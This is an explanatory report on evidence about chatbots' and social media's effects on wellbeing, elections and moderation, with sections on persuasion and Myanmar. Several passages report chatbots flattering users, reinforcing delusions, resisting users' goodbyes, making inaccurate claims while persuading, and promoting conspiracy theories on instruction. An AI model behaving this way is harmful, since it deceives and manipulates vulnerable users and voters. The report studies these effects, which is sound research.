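*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pew survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in September and October 2025. Of the teenagers, 64% had used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. Some 16% had used one for casual conversation, and 12% had sought emotional support or advice from one. Only about half of parents thought their child used chatbots.

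In 2025, Common Sense Media, an organization that advises parents, found that roughly three quarters of US teenagers had used an AI *companion*. This figure is probably so much higher because the definition was looser. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in the same survey, the figure for emotional or mental health support specifically was again 12%. Young adults use chatbots for this support more than teenagers do. In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that one in five US adults under 30 got emotional support from chatbots.

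### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

Allcott and colleagues list experiments in which people stayed off social media for at least a week, and the oldest dates from 2016, twelve years after Facebook's launch. Research on chatbots began much sooner. By March 2025, a little over two years after ChatGPT's release, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had completed a randomized trial with 981 people.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked each participant to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, though some used it less. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. In the final version of the paper, they found no significant effect of any of these conditions on loneliness, socializing, emotional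 dependence or problematic use. The first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported some advantages for voice, which some people still quote even though the revised paper no longer supports them.

The finding that did hold up is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes on all four measures. The trial did not randomly assign how much people used it, so this finding has the same weakness as the old surveys of social media, though news coverage often treats it as proof that chatbots make people lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers accept that the season could explain this. Average use was just over five minutes a day, too little to reveal much about someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

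Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford varied the chatbot's personality more precisely. Inside a language model, a long list of numbers represents the conversation so far, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, in this case seeking a relationship with the user. They then push the model along that direction:

new internal state = old internal state + λ × relationship-seeking direction

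In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions of a model every weekday for a month. Another 1,506 talked to one only once. The versions differed in a setting called λ. At +1 the model joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user's life, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

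In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was four points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with warm versions reported six points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month for everyone. Both enjoyment and attachment peaked with a moderately warm model. A month of chatting did not discernibly improve psychological health. The results are a problem for developers because they usually train on early ratings, which overstated how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot later.

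*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took chatbots away from people who already relied on them, which neither of the trials above did. It used the design of the Facebook experiments with 625 US users of ChatGPT. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services for two weeks in one group and for a single day in the other.

| Service given up | Year | Participants | Extra time away | Effect, in standard deviations |
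|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2018 | About 1,700 | 4 weeks | Wellbeing up 0.09 |
| Facebook | 2020 | 19,857 | 5 weeks | Mood up 0.060 |
| Instagram | 2020 | 15,585 | 5 weeks | Mood up 0.041, not significant after correction |
| AI assistants | 2026 | 625 | 13 days | No significant change in mood; loneliness down 0.10 |

With 625 people, the chatbot trial could easily have missed a change in mood as small as the one found for Facebook. The drop in loneliness is more surprising, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done. Participants without AI saw more people in person but did not spend significantly more time working. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Loneliness was still lower two weeks after the ban ended.

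The result has weaknesses. In the two-week group, 86% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. If the more contented members of the one-day group were more likely to drop out, the study would overstate the gap. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for this, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Participants also knew what they had given up, and those who stayed off for two weeks earned $80, compared with under $6 for the one-day group. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not, which is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on heavy use.

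### Companion chatbots

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews short experiments in which companion chatbots temporarily eased loneliness. The chatbots helped more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard.

A longer study that compared a chatbot with real people had a different result. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The student pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have given them an advantage. New students also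 have a much better chance of turning a stranger into a friend than a housebound 85-year-old does. Fortune (2026) mentions a New York program in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined.

For longer periods there are only observational studies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use had lower wellbeing, and most of the link ran through time spent with other people. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 less time in company, and one standard deviation more time in company went with about 0.14 higher wellbeing:

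−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That association is very small, and its direction is uncertain because the researchers measured chatbot use, company and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. People may have turned to the app because they had nobody to see. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were also missing from that survey. Other work has found mixed results. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarizes a study in which users of companion chatbots described feeling validated and practicing social situations, but the analysis also found more expressions of distress among them.

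### Chatbots built to treat people

The best results come from chatbots that clinicians or psychologists designed for mental health care. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues written with mental health experts. The 210 participants had depression or anxiety, or were at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% among those who used Therabot, considerably more than in a group on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, so it doesn't show that Therabot works as well as one.

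*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, the wellness app that, in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, never tried to stop users from leaving. Among 486 students, those with the app had more positive feelings and less loneliness than those without it, but no less depression, anxiety or anger, possibly because many of the students had few symptoms to begin with.

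These trials show that a chatbot can help. They are weak evidence about what happens when someone tells ChatGPT about their depression, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT for general use and nobody is monitoring the conversation.

### Which causes carry over

Social comparison, the best-supported cause of early Facebook's harm to mental health, mostly does not apply to chatbots, because an ordinary chat has no peers whose lives look better than the user's own. Bullying also requires other people. Generative AI gives bullies new tools, such as fake nude images of classmates, but the humiliation happens when somebody shares the image, usually on a social platform or in a group chat.

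Chatbots could keep users from sleeping, as social media may, but the evidence is thin for both. Among nearly 12,000 British teenagers, Holly Scott and colleagues (2019) found that those who used social media for five or more hours a day were more likely to fall asleep late, though teenagers who can't sleep may also reach for their phones. A companion chatbot that answers every goodbye with a question could keep someone up, as a feed can. None of the chatbot trials described here reported on sleep.

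Displacement, the idea that time with a screen replaces time with people, has better support. Researchers proposed it for the internet in the 1990s. It cannot explain the Instagram result, because people who quit Instagram spent no more time offline. It fits the evidence on chatbots better, though they may displace contact less by filling time people would have spent going out, as feeds do, than by answering questions they would have asked a neighbor. Flattery may add to the effect. In a three-week study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, people assigned to more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person interactions than people assigned to less sycophantic ones, according to *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026).

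People who depend on a chatbot, like people who scroll compulsively, can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues found early signs of this pattern. But people who can't stop scrolling are rarely attached to the feed itself, while users of a companion chatbot may grieve when the company changes or closes it. Research on screen time is therefore of little help in working out how to end a relationship with a chatbot safely.

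Social media feeds offer no close precedent for the way chatbots can reinforce delusions. Someone who suspects that a neighbor is spying on them can find like-minded people on social media, but a sycophantic chatbot can agree with that exact suspicion, add details and remember them the next day. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned of this in 2023. Østergaard and colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose use of chatbots seemed to have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors seldom ask about chatbots, or lower, because a delusion that features a chatbot might have grown without one. An ethical trial could hardly settle whether chatbots cause this harm, so the evidence will probably have to come from medical records and companies' own data, such as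 OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis.

Another problem specific to chatbots is that they can respond poorly to a user in crisis, as several lawsuits over users' deaths allege. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but all three chatbots answered intermediate-risk questions inconsistently. Developers have since replaced those models. Social media companies face the same emergencies less directly. Facebook has used software since 2017 to find posts by people who may be suicidal, but friends, moderators or emergency services respond, whereas in a chat the company's own software writes the reply.

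## What have they done to elections and public information?

A false story can change an election only if somebody makes it, it reaches voters, and it persuades some of them. Social media mainly changed how stories reach people, because a post from an unknown account can spread to millions without any newspaper or broadcaster agreeing to carry it. Generative AI makes false text, pictures and voices cheap to produce. It may also make persuasion easier, since a chatbot can argue with one voter at a time. In rough terms:

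votes changed = voters reached × share of them who change their vote

A campaign that makes a thousand times as many fake pictures therefore gains nothing if no more voters see them or believe them.

### How false news travels

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied stories that fact-checking organizations had investigated and that had circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. About 3 million people had tweeted them in some 126,000 cascades, each made up of an original tweet and its retweets. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after the researchers accounted for the original poster's follower count and activity. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

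False stories were more novel than true ones and drew more surprise and disgust in the replies, which may be why people shared them more. Automated accounts don't explain the difference, because they sped up true and false stories equally. Engagement ranking can't explain most of it either, because Twitter did not start ranking its main feed until 2016.

Later work has narrowed the finding. In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size and found that most of the differences in shape disappeared. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022), that the two differ "primarily in the basic infectiousness of their spreading process". People retweet falsehoods more readily, but true and false cascades of the same size spread in mostly the same way. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the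 American voters they studied on Twitter in 2016 accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. A retweet also doesn't show that the person believed the story, let alone that it changed their vote.

### What happened when Facebook changed its feeds

Academics and Meta staff ran experiments around the 2020 US presidential election to test whether feeds change political attitudes. The academics took no pay from Meta, had the final say over the analysis, and could publish whatever they found.

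*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment, which reduced how much people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Another experiment, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, showed people the newest posts first. One hypothesis was that this would reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a third experiment, which removed political ads.

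| Change | Participants | What they saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources, three months | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share was 36%, against 54% in the control group | No detectable effect |
| Newest posts first, three months | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and more untrustworthy material | No detectable effect |
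| No political ads, six weeks | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | No political ads in the feed | No detectable effect, including on turnout |

Nyhan and colleagues had enough participants to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of their eight measures, which included dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. Any effects may have been small partly because politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

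Around the start of November 2020, partway through the chronological-feed experiment, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to University College Dublin. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which used the ranked feed. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a ranked one that carried less misinformation than usual, and its readers did not know this. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

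This criticism mainly weakens the finding that ranking shows people less untrustworthy material than a chronological feed does. It also weakens the findings on attitudes, because the researchers ran their final surveys after the emergency changes had begun. If Facebook's normal feed was polarizing people, these temporary changes could have hidden some of the effect.

### Two experiments on X

Newer experiments on X did change attitudes. In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign, without needing X's permission. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. People shown fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those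 shown more felt about two points colder. The experiment moved only these posts, whereas Nyhan and colleagues had moved down everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs. This may be why it found a larger effect in less time.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from chronological to ranked moved towards conservative positions, for example on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but they did not come to dislike the other party more. Switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch.

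This could plausibly explain the 2020 results. By then most participants had used a ranked feed for years, and three months without it would not undo their earlier choices about whom to follow. But Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 were very different platforms, so the explanation still needs to be tested directly. All of these experiments took place in the United States, and they can't rule out harm of the kind seen in Myanmar, where hatred spread on Facebook before and during mass violence.

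### The deepfakes of 2024

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI to do serious damage. Experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Semafor's *Social media companies, lawmakers grapple with misinformation ahead of 2024 election* described a poll in which about 80% of respondents thought misinformation of any kind could influence the result.

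An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute was more skeptical. It predicted many more deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people or events) but argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is distribution, which generative AI does not make easier. Its example was a crude AI image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in 2023. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The hoax spread because the account that posted it had bought a Twitter blue check mark, which made it look like a news organization, and because verified accounts with large followings retweeted the image.

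The evidence from 2024 mostly supports the essay. In January, a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Biden won it easily, and the consultant was fined $6 million. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that such content had meaningfully affected the British or European results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They estimated that the deceptive ones would have cost a few hundred dollars at most to make without AI.

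Deepfakes may still have changed some votes. Meta's figure covers only what fact-checkers looked at, and nobody can count what circulated in private messages. But the year's most dramatic case of alleged online interference concerned how content was distributed. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports that coordinated accounts had promoted that round's winner on TikTok.

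### The 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were using AI-generated material in paid advertising. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing Poynter, puts the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. That implies a 2024 total of at most about $60,000, so the multiple is large mainly because such ads were rare then. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the 2026 ads.

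The money went toward showing the ads to voters, which costs as much as it did before AI. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, projected about $10.8 billion of spending for the whole election cycle, so ads made with AI would be less than 2% of the total.

Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage. Others made deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The 70% figure does not separate these uses, although a missing label matters much more on the fake monologue than on a generated picture of a wheat field.

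These figures measure spending and disclosure, not effects on voters. The Democrats won the midterms despite the imbalance in AI ads, but that proves little, because many other things affect an election. Research on ordinary political advertising suggests that any effect was small. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point of the vote for ordinary advertising.

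### How well chatbots persuade

Conversations with chatbots have larger effects, at least in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

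The researchers tried eight ways of arguing. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they just told it to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which was Cambridge Analytica's selling point, added less than half a point on average.

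The most persuasive chatbots were often the least accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to rely on facts, compared with 78% when they gave it other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

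When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive, so falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. A likelier explanation is that people respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more wrong. A developer could therefore make a chatbot less truthful just by training it to be convincing. The researchers built a reward model, like those developers train on user approval, to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small, free model from about 6 points to 9, and similar tuning made such models slightly less accurate.

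Changing votes is harder than changing opinions about policy. In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support moved by two to three points on a 100-point scale according to Vargiu and Nai, or by nearly four according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. A three-point shift does not mean that 3% of people would vote differently, since most would still prefer the same candidate. PsyPost reported a larger effect on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, where support among skeptics rose by nearly 15 points. In the United States, Canada and Poland, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

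According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, it was an open question why facts work so well for chatbots. Later experiments suggest that speed is much of the answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched chatbots against elite debaters, four of them world champions. The chatbots moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could barely tell which partners were giving them false information.

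Most of the effect fades. A month after the British experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. When the 2026 team contacted people again after five to ten months, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points.

A campaign would also struggle to get voters into these conversations. The participants were volunteers in a paid study, and those in Lin's experiment knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Suppose a campaign persuaded 2% of voters to chat for ten minutes, and 3% of those changed their vote:

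0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006

That is six votes in every 10,000, enough to matter only in a very close race. The campaign could skip the chat if a single message worked as well, but the evidence on that is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic message, while in the much larger British experiment conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive.

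A company that runs a popular chatbot does not have this problem, because people already ask the chatbot political questions. If OpenAI or Google tilted its chatbot's answers, on purpose or by accident, it could reach far more voters than a campaign's own chatbot. The nearest social media precedent is the X experiment, in which the company's ranking moved users' opinions in one direction. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, so suspicion offers some protection, but only if users notice the bias.

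### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analysis, and the main result was the same.

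To find out why the chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand removed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people (*Just the Facts*, 2026). The chatbot still worked when they announced its aim in advance, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced it with a single tailored message. Only forbidding it to use facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect, though many psychologists had thought that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional or social needs.

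A chatbot can also argue the other way. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Belief, on a 100-point scale, changed as follows:

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
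|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, but one instruction to be accurate removed more than half of the harmful effect and little of the helpful one. Some harm remained because a model can mislead by presenting true facts selectively. In a further test, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted the theories when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Developers have since released newer models, but GPT-5.2's result shows that a company can build a capable model that resists such instructions.

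Two further results are encouraging. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also more cautious about posting than about believing. Arguments against a theory cut the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points, whereas arguments for it had little effect on sharing. The posts were mock-ups, so the test measured only what people intended to share.

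In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which side the chatbot took. An ordinary chatbot may correct someone who brings it a conspiracy theory, or it may be sycophantic and agree. The experiments show that chatbots *can* reduce false beliefs, but not whether everyday use reduces them on balance.

### AI-generated material in social feeds

Much of the AI-generated material on social platforms has no political aim. In 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that posted large numbers of AI images, such as pictures of Jesus made of shrimp. The pages did this mostly to build an audience they could sell to or defraud. Facebook's recommender system showed the images to people who did not follow the pages, and one image was viewed 40 million times. A spammer can post hundreds of images, see which one the system recommends, and make more like it. In 2025, the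 video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI-generated. Zhen Sun and colleagues estimated that the AI-written share of posts on Medium and Quora rose from about 2% in early 2022 to nearly 40% in late 2024, though on Reddit it was still under 3%. Detection software makes mistakes, so these shares are approximate.

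*Governance of AI-Generated Content* compares the written rules of 40 popular platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Of these, 27 had explicit rules for AI-generated material, while the other 13 relied on their general ones. The rules fall into six groups:

| Type of rule or measure | Platforms, of 27 |
|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to AI material | 25 |
| Ask users to disclose it, or label it | 18 |
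| Give users information or controls | 17 |
| Limit what the platform's own AI tools produce | 14 |
| Restrict earning money from it | 6 |
| Restrict posting it even if it breaks no other rule | 5 |

Most platforms treat a harmful AI image like any other harmful image, which is sensible because a faked photograph does the same damage however it was made. But this approach does little to limit the quantity of AI content. A thousand dull, harmless videos break no rule, and only a few platforms restrict such videos or the money they earn.

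Labels are the most common AI-specific measure, but platforms disagree about what to label. TikTok's label covers anything AI has generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv's covers only work made entirely or mostly by AI. Labels also indicate how a post was made, not whether it is accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Notes that correct a specific claim seem to have more effect. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports sizable drops in engagement with posts on X after the appearance of a note, which users write and rate, although a post may already have spread widely by then.

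The platforms also produce AI material themselves. Seventeen of the 40 offered their own generative tools to users, and ten used generative AI for tasks such as summarizing users' posts or answering questions. Quora, for example, puts AI-generated answers under some users' questions, so it both makes and distributes those answers.

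## What happens in the countries and languages the companies know least?

A company can enforce its rules only on posts it can read. For years, Facebook could not read most posts in Myanmar, a Southeast Asian country of about 50 million people where it was the dominant website. During those years, Myanmar's army and its supporters used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country.

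### How Facebook became the internet in Myanmar

In 2012 only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The next year the government opened the phone market to foreign companies, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription. Phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and for many people it was the only site they visited, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

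Facebook's role in this is partly disputed. Rohingya plaintiffs allege that the company arranged for phones to come with Facebook already installed. The former head of Telenor Myanmar, one of the phone companies, told Reuters that the free-data offer was entirely Telenor's idea.

Facebook received warnings as early as November 2013, when Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, met one of its vice presidents to describe anti-Rohingya posts. In 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler sent the company examples, including a page whose name called for the genocide of Muslims. Facebook removed that page. That July two men died in riots in Mandalay after a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and the government briefly blocked Facebook. Chris Tun, a consultant, then put officials in touch with the company. He recalled having to translate the posts into English for it. In 2015 Schissler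 and the entrepreneur David Madden each gave talks at Facebook's headquarters about the danger.

The company had very few people who could act on such warnings. In 2014 it had one Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin. Reviewers in Manila who handled posts from Myanmar spoke English.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
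| 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 18 million (June figure) | 180,000 |

Users also had trouble reporting posts, because the forms were at first in English. Activists complained for six weeks about a photograph of an aid worker with a caption calling him a traitor. Facebook had rejected the complaint because they had reported the photograph and not the caption. Software was little help, because most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, an encoding of Burmese letters that differs from the international standard and that Facebook's tools read poorly. In 2018 Facebook's translation feature translated a call to kill every Muslim in the country as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

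### What investigators have established

In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya insurgents, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled nine to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that the court said the evidence showed Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya.

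The army's use of Facebook is well documented. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), examined 43 pages active in the second half of 2017. Many shared administrators or internet addresses, and the same material often appeared on several pages within minutes. The IIMM concluded that they formed a single network with clear ties to the military. It found 10,485 items of hate speech, and 37 of the pages showed no outward link to the army, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*. Facebook removed the pages in August 2018, a year after the campaign began.

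That year the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission's final report said that the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed a thorough and independent examination. This was more cautious than an often-quoted remark by the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, who had said in March, as Time reported, that social media had played a "determining role".

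Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy, which interviewed 60 people in Myanmar. Warofka (2018), a product policy manager at Facebook, presented the findings in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* and accepted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that news outlets had presented this as a fuller admission than BSR's report supported.

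Warofka also wrote that Facebook acted on roughly 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 and found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. The 63% covers only the items Facebook acted on, so it does not measure how much hate speech Facebook missed.

Myanmar's army ran a hate campaign on Facebook, and Facebook ignored or mishandled years of warnings. It remains unproven that Facebook's ranking pushed hateful posts to more people because they drew more engagement, or that fewer people would have died without it. The first claim is plausible, since Facebook's feed rewarded angry posts elsewhere, but outsiders lack the data to check it. Facebook told the UN mission that it had no figures on hate speech by country. The campaign group Human Rights Myanmar spent months in 2025 and 2026 trying to measure amplification but gave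 up because the platforms disclosed too little.

Myanmar's history complicates the second claim. Violence in 2012 displaced 140,000 people, most of them Muslims, when only about one person in a hundred in the country was online. Persecution of the Rohingya did not depend on Facebook, though Facebook could still have made it worse.

### What the victims have received

Two Rohingya women sued Meta in the United States on behalf of others, seeking at least $150 billion. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the case in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). It held that Section 230 protects a platform when it chooses which users' posts to show, so it never tested the women's account of the facts. All three judges added that the earlier rulings that bound them had stretched the law too far. By June the women had asked for a rehearing before more of the court's judges,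 and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

The International Court of Justice's genocide ruling, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), requires Myanmar to pay compensation, in an amount the court will set later. The ruling has a section on the army's Facebook network and includes hate speech among the factors relevant to genocidal intent. Meta was not a party to the case. If Myanmar does not pay, the court can only report it to the UN Security Council.

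According to Amnesty International, Meta turned down a smaller request from Rohingya refugees, who asked it to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh. More than nine years after the expulsions, Meta has paid the victims no compensation.

A similar claim from Ethiopia has moved slowly. Gunmen killed Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, in 2021. Abrham says Facebook promoted posts calling for his father's murder and ignored his requests to remove them. He sued Meta in Kenya in 2022, and by August 2026 no court had heard the case, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026).

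### Cheap to offer, costly to moderate

Once a social media platform exists, adding another million users costs its owner little, wherever they live. Extending moderation to another language costs more, because it requires reviewers, examples to train the software, and people who know the local slurs and politics. The company must pay for much of this even if the language brings in few users and little advertising. In the last quarter of 2018, Facebook earned about $35 per user in the United States and Canada and about $3 per user in the Asia-Pacific region.

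Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 show how unevenly Facebook divided its effort. *The New York Times* reported that 87% of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North America had only about 10% of daily users. Treating the US and North American shares as the same, the difference per user is:

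(87 ÷ 10) ÷ (13 ÷ 90) ≈ 60

Facebook objected that the figures left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The figures also cover misinformation but not hate speech, so "sixty times" is a rough estimate for one part of moderation. Other platforms also had gaps in language coverage. In 2023 X told the European Union that it had 2,294 moderators working in English, 81 in German and one in Dutch.

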